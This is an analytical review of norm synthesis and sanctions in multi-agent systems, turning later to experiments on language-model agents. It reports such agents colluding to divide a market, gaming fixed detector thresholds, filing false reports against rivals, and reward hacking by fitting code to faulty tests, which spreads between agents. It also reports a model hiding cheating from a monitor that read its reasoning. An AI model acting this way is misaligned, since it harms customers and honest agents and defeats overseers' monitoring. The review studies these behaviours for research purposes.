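Online norm synthesis starts without existing norms. Javier Morales and colleagues developed a series of programs for it, beginning with IRON. According to Dell'Anna and colleagues, these programs create norms while the system is running, when the agents' behaviour leads to an undesirable state. Each norm forbids an action in a particular situation. After a collision at a junction, for example, a program could forbid cars to enter while another car is approaching from the right. A later program, Lion, is designed to restrict agents as little as possible. According to Dell'Anna, it uses a graph that shows which norms are more general versions of others, and replaces specific norms with general ones where possible. The norms these programs create cannot express a pattern over time, such as a speed limit that applies from one point on a road to another.

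### A separate incentive for each agent

*Inducing Desirable Behaviour through an Incentives Infrastructure* (Centeno, Billhardt and Ossowski, 2010) proposes a different incentive for each agent, whereas all drivers on the ring road face the same sanction in the same traffic. Its motivating example is a peer-to-peer network, in which users download files from one another. If the network charges heavy users a higher fee, rich users will ignore it. Blocking users from requesting files from too many neighbours serves no purpose when few users are online.

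They assign each agent an "incentivator", a program that learns what influences that agent. The incentivator first ranks the agent's possible actions by their value to the system. It then chooses something to change about the consequences of the best action, such as the agent's money, and tells the agent. It scores the attempt +1 if the agent performs the action and −1 if not, and updates its estimate *Q* of how well this kind of incentive works:

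new *Q* = old *Q* + *α* × (score − old *Q*)

If *α* is 0.5 and *Q* starts at 0, two successes raise *Q* to 0.5 and then 0.75, and a refusal after that lowers it to −0.125. The incentivator usually picks the incentive with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another. Before making an offer, it checks that the system would still do at least as well as it would with the agent's next best action.

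Centeno and colleagues ran the experiment on a grid and left the file-sharing network for future work. Thirty agents started in the middle, and their goals were to reach a corner, stand on squares of a favourite colour and save money. The system's goals were to keep them near the middle and to collect money. The researchers compared incentivators with a norm that fined every agent 50 for going more than 10 squares from the middle. An incentivator could also change the colour of a square, which might influence an agent that cared little about money.

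Centeno and colleagues describe the results as promising for both the agents and the system. But the comparison favoured the incentivators, because they could adapt while the fine stayed at 50. The incentivators could also predict the result of every action. No agent's actions affected the others, whereas in a file-sharing network they would.

### Agents with a reason to mislead

A designer who learns from agents' behaviour gives them a reason to behave differently during the learning period. Suppose a driver gains 2 euros per trip by speeding and the designer always catches speeding. The fine starts at 1 euro. For the first ten trips it rises by 1 euro after each violation, and then it stays fixed. If the driver speeds on the first trip, it makes a profit of 1 euro, but the fine rises to 2 euros and speeding is no longer profitable. If it obeys for all ten trips, the fine stays at 1 euro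 and it can make 1 euro by speeding on every later trip.

If the designer keeps revising the fine, this profit lasts only until the next revision. Charging every driver the same fine also helps, because one driver among a hundred can change the violation rate by at most one percentage point and so has little influence on the fine.

Personal incentives remove that second protection. Suppose uploading a file costs a user 1 euro and the incentivator offers 2. By refusing ten times, the user gives up a net gain of 10 euros. If the incentivator then offers 3, the user gains an extra euro per upload and recovers the loss after ten uploads. The check on the system's own interest limits how high the offer can go, but does not stop the user from holding out for that limit. Centeno and colleagues recognise the related problem that the incentivator cannot tell whether an agent acted because of the incentive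 or would have acted anyway. Their incentivator occasionally tries other incentives to find out, but an agent that understands the method can refuse during those experiments too.

Dell'Anna assumes that the designer has an accurate estimate of the agents' preferences and that the agents behave consistently over time. He suggests that agents could declare their preferences before entering, or that a program could infer them from behaviour. Neither method works if agents gain by misleading the designer. Wu and colleagues' auction rewards honest reports, but it applies to payments for giving up actions, not to fines.

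Learning agents may also find ways around a norm without violating it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which a program earns its reward in a way its designer did not intend. For example, if a car park exempts ambulances on call, an ambulance could learn to arrange calls so that it can park.

### Rules that keep changing

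If drivers take a week to notice a new fine and the program revises it every day, the program measures their response to an old fine. Waiting a week after each change solves this, but then five revisions take more than a month and fifty take almost a year. Drivers' preferences may change in that time, and Dell'Anna acknowledges that the program would then have to re-evaluate what it had learned.

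He also notes that very different requirements can make a system less stable, which is a reason to prefer small changes. Where revisions are costly, he suggests revising only the norms with the largest estimated effect on the objective. These limits make the norms easier to follow but slow the search.

The search can also be dangerous, because the program has to let agents violate the norm without penalty to test whether a sanction of 0 works. This may be acceptable for a norm about lap times, but not for one that prevents fatal collisions, so a designer would have to exclude some sanctions from the search.

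### One rule or many prices

For Castelfranchi, a norm addresses a class of agents, and a person who accepts it expects others in that class to comply. Dell'Anna and colleagues' method still addresses drivers as a class, since the sanction depends on the traffic, not on the driver. An incentivator, by contrast, makes private offers, so two users who do the same thing may receive different rewards. A user who earns 2 euros for an upload and learns that a neighbour earns 3 for the same upload has a reason to demand more.

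However, equal fines have less effect on rich agents, which was Centeno and colleagues' original complaint. The French city dealt with this by scaling its day-care fines to parents' income, using the same formula for everyone. A designer of software agents who can verify their owners' wealth could do the same, but a formula based on income cannot capture every difference in what agents want.

Centeno and colleagues end by proposing to combine incentives with norms. For instance, a file-sharing network could set the same minimum upload for all users, apply the same sanction to anyone who falls short, and use personal incentives only for uploads above the minimum.

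## Norms and sanctions tested on language-model agents

Dell'Anna and colleagues could calculate how many simulated drivers a sanction would deter because they had specified the drivers' preferences themselves. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) contrast agents built on language models with traditional agents, which run on beliefs, goals and plans written by a programmer. A language-model agent's behaviour comes from its training and prompt instead of preferences someone has specified, and even its developers cannot easily determine what it will pursue. But it can read a norm in plain language, so a designer can try telling it the rule before building a way to enforce it.

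### Choices that change with the wording

An equilibrium prediction assumes that an agent's preferences stay the same as long as the payoffs do. Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve open models in standard economic games in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the delivery robots' payoffs, one model never cooperated and several always did. Reversing the order in which the two actions were listed, without changing the payoffs, cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points and another's by 40. Asking a third model to reason step by step before answering cut its cooperation by 99 points.

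The models also had trouble adjusting to a changed incentive. In the ultimatum game, one agent proposes a split of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejection normally pays nothing, but in one version it paid the responder 40 points, so a responder should have rejected any offer below 40. Only one of the twelve models did so consistently, and it was the only one trained to reason at length. Another accepted every offer, even one of 10 points.

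These models are small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and the strongest current models may be steadier. But the designer of an open system doesn't choose which models are used. Payoffs still affect behaviour on average. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), three models cooperated more in a public-goods game when the common pool paid a higher return, both in English and in Vietnamese, though cooperation often fell faster in Vietnamese. A designer can therefore expect a larger incentive to shift behaviour in the intended direction, but can't calculate how large it has to be.

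### A market with three regimes

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared a rule in the prompt with a rule backed by sanctions. In the experiment, two language-model agents each run a firm that makes two products. Every round, each firm chooses how much of each to make, up to 100 units in total, and the price of a product falls as total output rises. Economists call this Cournot competition. The agents cannot talk to each other, but they see past prices, quantities and profits and keep notes for later rounds.

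Suppose one firm makes product A for 40 dollars a unit and product B for 50, and the other firm has the opposite costs. Each product sells for 100 dollars minus 50 cents for every unit of it the two firms produce, as in the experiment by Lin and colleagues that this one builds on. The firms can compete in both products, or each can make only the one that costs it less.

| | Each firm's output of its cheaper product | Output of its other product | Price | Profit per firm |
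|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition (Nash equilibrium) | 46.7 | 26.7 | 63.33 | 1,444 |
| Market division | 60 | 0 | 70 | 1,800 |

Dividing the market earns each firm 356 dollars more per round, at the customers' expense. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that language-model firms come to do this without being told to.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measure collusion by comparing how far each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product (concentration) with the values in the Nash equilibrium. They then assign each run a tier from 0 (no excess) to 4 (severe). A run reaches tier 4 if, for example, specialisation exceeds its equilibrium value by more than 150% or concentration by more than 80%. In the table, full market division exceeds the equilibrium values by 267% for specialisation and 86% for concentration.

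In the first regime, the firms had no rule. In the second, a notice in the prompt prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, without a penalty. In the third, programs enforced a public graph of rules.

### The rule graph, the detector and the sanctions

The graph is a machine-readable file that lists the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. It resembles the finite-state norms of Alechina and colleagues, but its states mostly attach consequences to past conduct rather than making actions unavailable.

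| State | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Active | None |
| Warned | A public notice |
| Fined | A loss of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and at least 200 dollars |
| Suspended | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds |
| Credited | A short period of rehabilitation |

After each round, a detector, which is an ordinary program without a language model, checks the public market data for four signals: firms changing output in the same direction at once, firms' outputs staying unusually close together, one firm dominating a product, and firms specialising. When the signals cross fixed thresholds, it opens a case. A second program, the controller, then moves the firm along one of the listed transitions, applies the consequence and adds an entry to a permanent log. The controller can impose only the sanctions in the file.

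A firm that keeps dividing the market first gets a warning, then escalating fines. Two consecutive rounds of recovery earn it a credit that lowers the fine by one level, and continued good conduct returns it to the active state. Every round, its prompt lists its status, the other firm's status and what it has to do to recover.

The designers start from the deterrence condition and count the extra profit from collusion as the gain. In the example above, that gain is 356 dollars, and the lowest fine takes 630 dollars from a profit of 1,800. The expected fine outweighs the gain if the chance of being fined is at least 56%. With the highest fine, a 20% chance is enough.

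### What enforcement changed

GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the firms in six configurations, three with one model running both firms and three with a different model running each firm. Each configuration played 15 runs per regime, for a total of 90 per regime.

| | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs at tier 1 (mild) | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
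| Runs at tier 2 | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Runs at tier 3 | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Runs at tier 4 (severe) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The enforced rule lowered the mean tier in all six configurations, but the prompted rule made no reliable difference. Under the prompted rule, the mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with Grok-4 Fast and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini. Each mean comes from only 15 runs, so chance may account for much of either shift.

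The controller imposed 427 fines, nearly five per run, along with 303 warnings and 12 suspensions. This differs from the equilibrium analysis of the speeding game, in which nobody pays a sufficient fine because the robots foresee it and slow down. The firms were told about the penalties from the start but still incurred them, so they either learned from being fined or, in some cases, hardly responded. In one run, a firm operated by GPT-5 Mini had paid 3,028 dollars by round 25, faced a penalty rate of 100% and had no clean round to count towards its recovery.

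How much of the improvement came from the fines is also unclear. The notices in the third regime told the firms every round to diversify and to avoid lasting market division, so a firm that gave no weight to money could have complied by following the advice. The prompted rule in the second regime was less practical because it banned specialisation but also told each firm to set the quantities that maximised its own profit, and specialising is profitable in this market. The experiment therefore compares a general prohibition with a package of fines, feedback and specific advice. Separating their effects would have required a regime with the notices but no fines, and another with fines but no advice.

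The detector and the collusion tier also rely on largely the same measurements, so firms could learn to look competitive on them while customers still pay too much. Suppose each firm in the example makes 30 units of each product. The price is 70 dollars, as under market division, and each firm earns 1,500 dollars, more than in competition. But neither firm specialises or dominates a product, so the run would count as tier 0. The detector might register that the two outputs never diverge, but the published measure of success would not. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may game fixed thresholds, and that a market of two firms leaves out contracts, private information and communication.

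### When agents report one another

The detector in the Cournot market needs only quantities, which are public, but no simple formula can determine whether an advertisement is deceptive. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) therefore has agents monitor one another. Marketing agents compete for the votes of simulated social media users, chatbots compete in pairs to give the answer that users prefer, and fishing agents share a lake whose stock regrows. The prompts contain norms adapted from real policies, such as Meta's advertising standards. Any agent can report another, and an agent that the system removes earns nothing from then on.

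In each simulation, the researchers set up half the agents to comply. For the other half, they trained some models on harmful material unrelated to the three environments, such as bad medical advice, and prompted others to win at all costs, in some versions also encouraging them to misuse reporting.

At first, the system removed every agent that anyone reported. With the retrained agents, it removed compliant agents almost as fast as violators in the marketing and chatbot environments, because non-compliant agents filed false reports against their competitors without having been trained to do so. In the fishery, the same kind of agent reported mostly real violations. A rival's overfishing reduces everyone's catch, so reporting it also benefits the reporter. Agents prompted to win at all costs were less selective, and their false reports emptied the fishery within three rounds.

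Alechina and colleagues' token scheme ruled out false reports by assuming that whoever finds a violation can prove it to everyone at almost no cost. Ye and Steinhardt do without that assumption and compare four ways of weighing reports:

- **Checking.** A small language model reads the accused agent's recent actions, and the system removes the agent only if the model finds a clear violation.
- **Checking with a penalty.** If the check rejects a report, the system removes the reporter.
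- **Reliability scores.** The system keeps a score for each agent, based on its past reports, and gives more weight to reports from reliable agents.
- **Escalating scores.** Each further false report counts more heavily than the last, so it takes more valid reports to offset.

Under the third method, an agent with *v* valid and *f* false reports has a reliability of

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

A newcomer therefore starts at 2/3. When one agent reports another, the system adds the reporter's score to a running total against the accused, and checks the accused once the total reaches 2/3, so one report from a newcomer is enough. The escalating version replaces *f* with 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*), so a newcomer's score falls to 1/3 after one false report and 1/6 after two. Four reports from agents with a score of 1/6 are then needed to trigger a check.

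The difference matters most for agents that mix true and false reports. The table shows how many valid reports an agent needs to bring its score back to 2/3.

| False reports | Simple score | Every false report counts triple | Escalating score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 36 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 330 |

An agent can keep full influence under the simple score while a third of its reports are false, but under the escalating score its reliability tends to zero if any fixed share of its reports, however small, is false.

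### How many compliant agents the system removes

The best mechanism removed half as many compliant agents as removal on report did, for the same share of violators removed. Ye and Steinhardt also summarise this trade-off in a single number. Removing agents at random would give a value of 1, while always removing twice as large a share of violators as of compliant agents, for example, would give a value of 2. The table gives this number for six of the twelve settings they tested.

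| Mechanism | Marketing, retrained | Marketing, prompted | Chatbots, retrained | Chatbots, prompted | Fishery, retrained | Fishery, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal on report | 1.33 | 1.97 | 1.10 | 2.18 | 3.14 | 0.81 |
| Checking | 1.89 | 3.38 | 1.89 | 5.07 | 3.76 | 1.24 |
| Checking with a penalty | 1.95 | 1.73 | 0.72 | 3.87 | 4.23 | 1.62 |
| Reliability score | 2.30 | 3.26 | 1.41 | 3.35 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
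| Escalating score | 2.76 | 3.25 | 2.39 | 3.93 | 4.47 | 1.91 |

The escalating score ranked first or second in eleven of the twelve settings. It also needed less checking than the plain verifier in eight of them, because the system ignores reports from unreliable agents. Removing the author of a rejected report worked very well when false reports were frequent. However, it did worse than chance in one setting, because compliant agents also make mistakes and the small verifier sometimes rejects true reports.

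Small differences in the table are not reliable. When Ye and Steinhardt repeated the first setting with four random seeds instead of eight, the escalating score's result rose from 2.76 to 3.40, a larger change than the gap between the two reliability scores. The labels for which agents had actually violated a norm are also approximate. They came from a language model and matched those of a more expensive judge for 81% to 89% of agents.

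The experiment measures how well the system selects agents for removal, but doesn't show that any agent behaved better as a result. Agents could see which others had been removed, but not whose reports had passed the check or their own reliability scores, so the loss of influence could not deter false reporters. The escalating score thus works mainly as a filter. If agents could see their scores, some might report more carefully, and others might find ways to protect their influence. Ye and Steinhardt's analysis of the score assumes a constant share of false reports and doesn't cover agents that adapt to the score.

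### Punishment between equals

In both experiments, a central program imposed the sanctions. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the agents could sanction each other. Seven copies of a model played a public-goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent joined a group with or without sanctions and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pool. The game multiplied each pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among that group's members. Members of the sanctioning group then received 20 more tokens, which they could keep or spend on each other. Each token spent could raise another member's payoff by 1 or lower it by 3.

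If all seven agents join the same group, an agent gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it contributes to the pool. Self-interested agents should therefore contribute nothing and should not pay to punish others. In the sanctioning group, each would then end the round with 40 tokens, compared with 52 under full cooperation.

| | Average contribution | Share choosing the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
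|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Llama contributed as much as people did, but almost never punished. Every model in the study used rewards more than punishment, whereas people mostly punished. The reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview often contributed little or nothing, and o1-mini cited its own payoff as the reason. Of the models, o1-mini came closest to what game theory predicts, as did the reasoning model in the ultimatum game. If this pattern held more widely, designers could rely more on equilibrium analysis but less on agents cooperating unprompted. The evidence is thin, however, because most models played five runs, two reasoning models played only one, and all the models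 are now old. The results also varied, with o3-mini consistently contributing half of its tokens regardless of what the others did.

When language models do punish, contributions can fall. In Bin Tareaf's version of the game, the option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which he could make the comparison. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment and did not change in two that never punished. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) suggests one reason, since some of its models directed more punishment at agents that contributed more. In the deterrence condition, this means agents are more likely to be fined for complying than for violating, so a larger fine gives them a stronger reason to violate the norm.

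Agents that write their own rules seem to avoid this kind of punishment. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents deliberated about rules for their group in 30 runs. They proposed many penalties, all for an administrator to impose, and none that an agent would give up its own resources to inflict on another. They therefore left the designer to work out who enforces the norm.

Even a sanction aimed at the right agent may have no effect. In a simulated society described in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study and carried on as before. Its profile instructed it to create conflict, and in its written reasoning it treated a report against it as more conflict rather than as a deterrent. In *Law in Silico* (2025), simulated crime rates fell as the prompt described harsher penalties, but the model was predicting how the people of a country would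 behave. This result may reflect the model's knowledge that people fear punishment, and it does not show that a sanction would deter the model itself.

### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether one agent's violation leads others to violate the norm, which none of the experiments above did. It used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An honest agent therefore had to fail the test or report the task. In some conditions, agents could also read a record of their teammates' submissions, which the system had labelled accepted or rejected.

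The figures below come from several experiments with the same model.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

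The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record cheated. Detecting the cheats did not stop other agents from copying them, and most agents still copied a teammate they knew an audit had punished. In Andrighetto and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, seeing a defector punished always strengthens the norm.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when honest agents stayed silent. The warnings named the faulty test and the rule but contained no threat. In small teams, one such warning cut the number of cheating agents from 54 of 84 to 18, but it was much less effective once the system had accepted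 the cheat, when 82% of agents still cheated.

Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. Alternatively, the record may give agents a working method, which would explain why they copy even rejected cheats. Changing the label but not the code shows that the method is only part of the explanation. However, an incentive could produce the same result, because agents can also infer from "accepted" that cheating is rewarded. Changes that did not affect the payoff are stronger evidence of a normative effect. A note in the record stating that the test was faulty did not make cheating any less likely to succeed, but it cut copying from 86% to 44% in GPT-4.1. In the model that Vaid used most, it cut copying only from 95% to 81%.

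Claude Opus 5.5 behaved quite differently from the other models. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Its prompt contained the same rule as the others', and it faced no sanction. Vaid warns against ranking developers on this basis, since Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

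### Whether the prompted rule was ever a norm

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude from the Cournot market that prohibitions in a prompt do not bind agents under pressure to optimise, and that designers should rely on incentives. Castelfranchi could accept their figures but reject this conclusion, because on his account a sentence works as a norm only if the agent recognises it as one, believes that it applies, and adopts the goal it prescribes. A firm that makes the product it can make most cheaply may not see this as "market division", in which case it never applied the norm to itself. Or it may see the conflict and put profit first because its prompt names profit as its objective, in which case it may have adopted the norm and then decided to violate it. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases, because it recorded quantities, which are the same in both.

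Vaid's results count against the general claim that rules in a prompt don't constrain agents. When agents worked alone, 93% obeyed a rule that nobody enforced. The rule was specific, offered an honest alternative to breaking it and was consistent with the rest of the prompt. But most of these agents broke it once the system appeared to approve of a violation, so they had not adopted it very firmly.

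The fines also do not establish that incentives work better than norms, because the enforced regime combined punishment with an explanation of what the firm had done wrong. In the Valencia experiment with students, that combination also worked better than either part alone. An incentive, like a norm, has to connect with something the agent already pursues, as the agent that ignored 54 sanctions illustrates.

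None of these experimenters stopped enforcing the rule to see whether agents would keep following it, a test that Conte and Castelfranchi's predictions suggest. The Cournot firms would suit this test because they carry their notes from round to round. If they returned to market division soon after the fines ended, they had complied because of the incentive. If they kept competing, their notes might show whether they still cited the rule or had merely failed to notice that enforcement was over.

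With open models, researchers can also look for signs of adoption inside the agent. Vaid trained a probe on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B to detect the message that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), agents scored 0.49 after seeing a cheat labelled as accepted and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label. The confidence intervals overlap, so the evidence is weak, but the probe measures something that earlier participants in the dispute could only infer from behaviour.

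Agents may not retain what they learn from a prompt. In Vaid's experiments, after seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A good norm could disappear just as easily. Bădică and colleagues point out that a fact given in a prompt holds only for that session, and that retraining is the nearest equivalent to a lasting change of belief. If so, a language model would have to internalise norms mostly during training.

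Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues propose training models on the record of cases, sanctions and recoveries that an enforced rule produces. Incentives would then instil the norm, much as Andrighetto and colleagues' internalisers stop calculating whether to comply once compliance has benefited them often enough. The risk is that models learn to hide violations instead. Vaid cites experiments by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's reasoning and the training penalised signs of cheating. Under strong optimisation, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that no longer revealed it.
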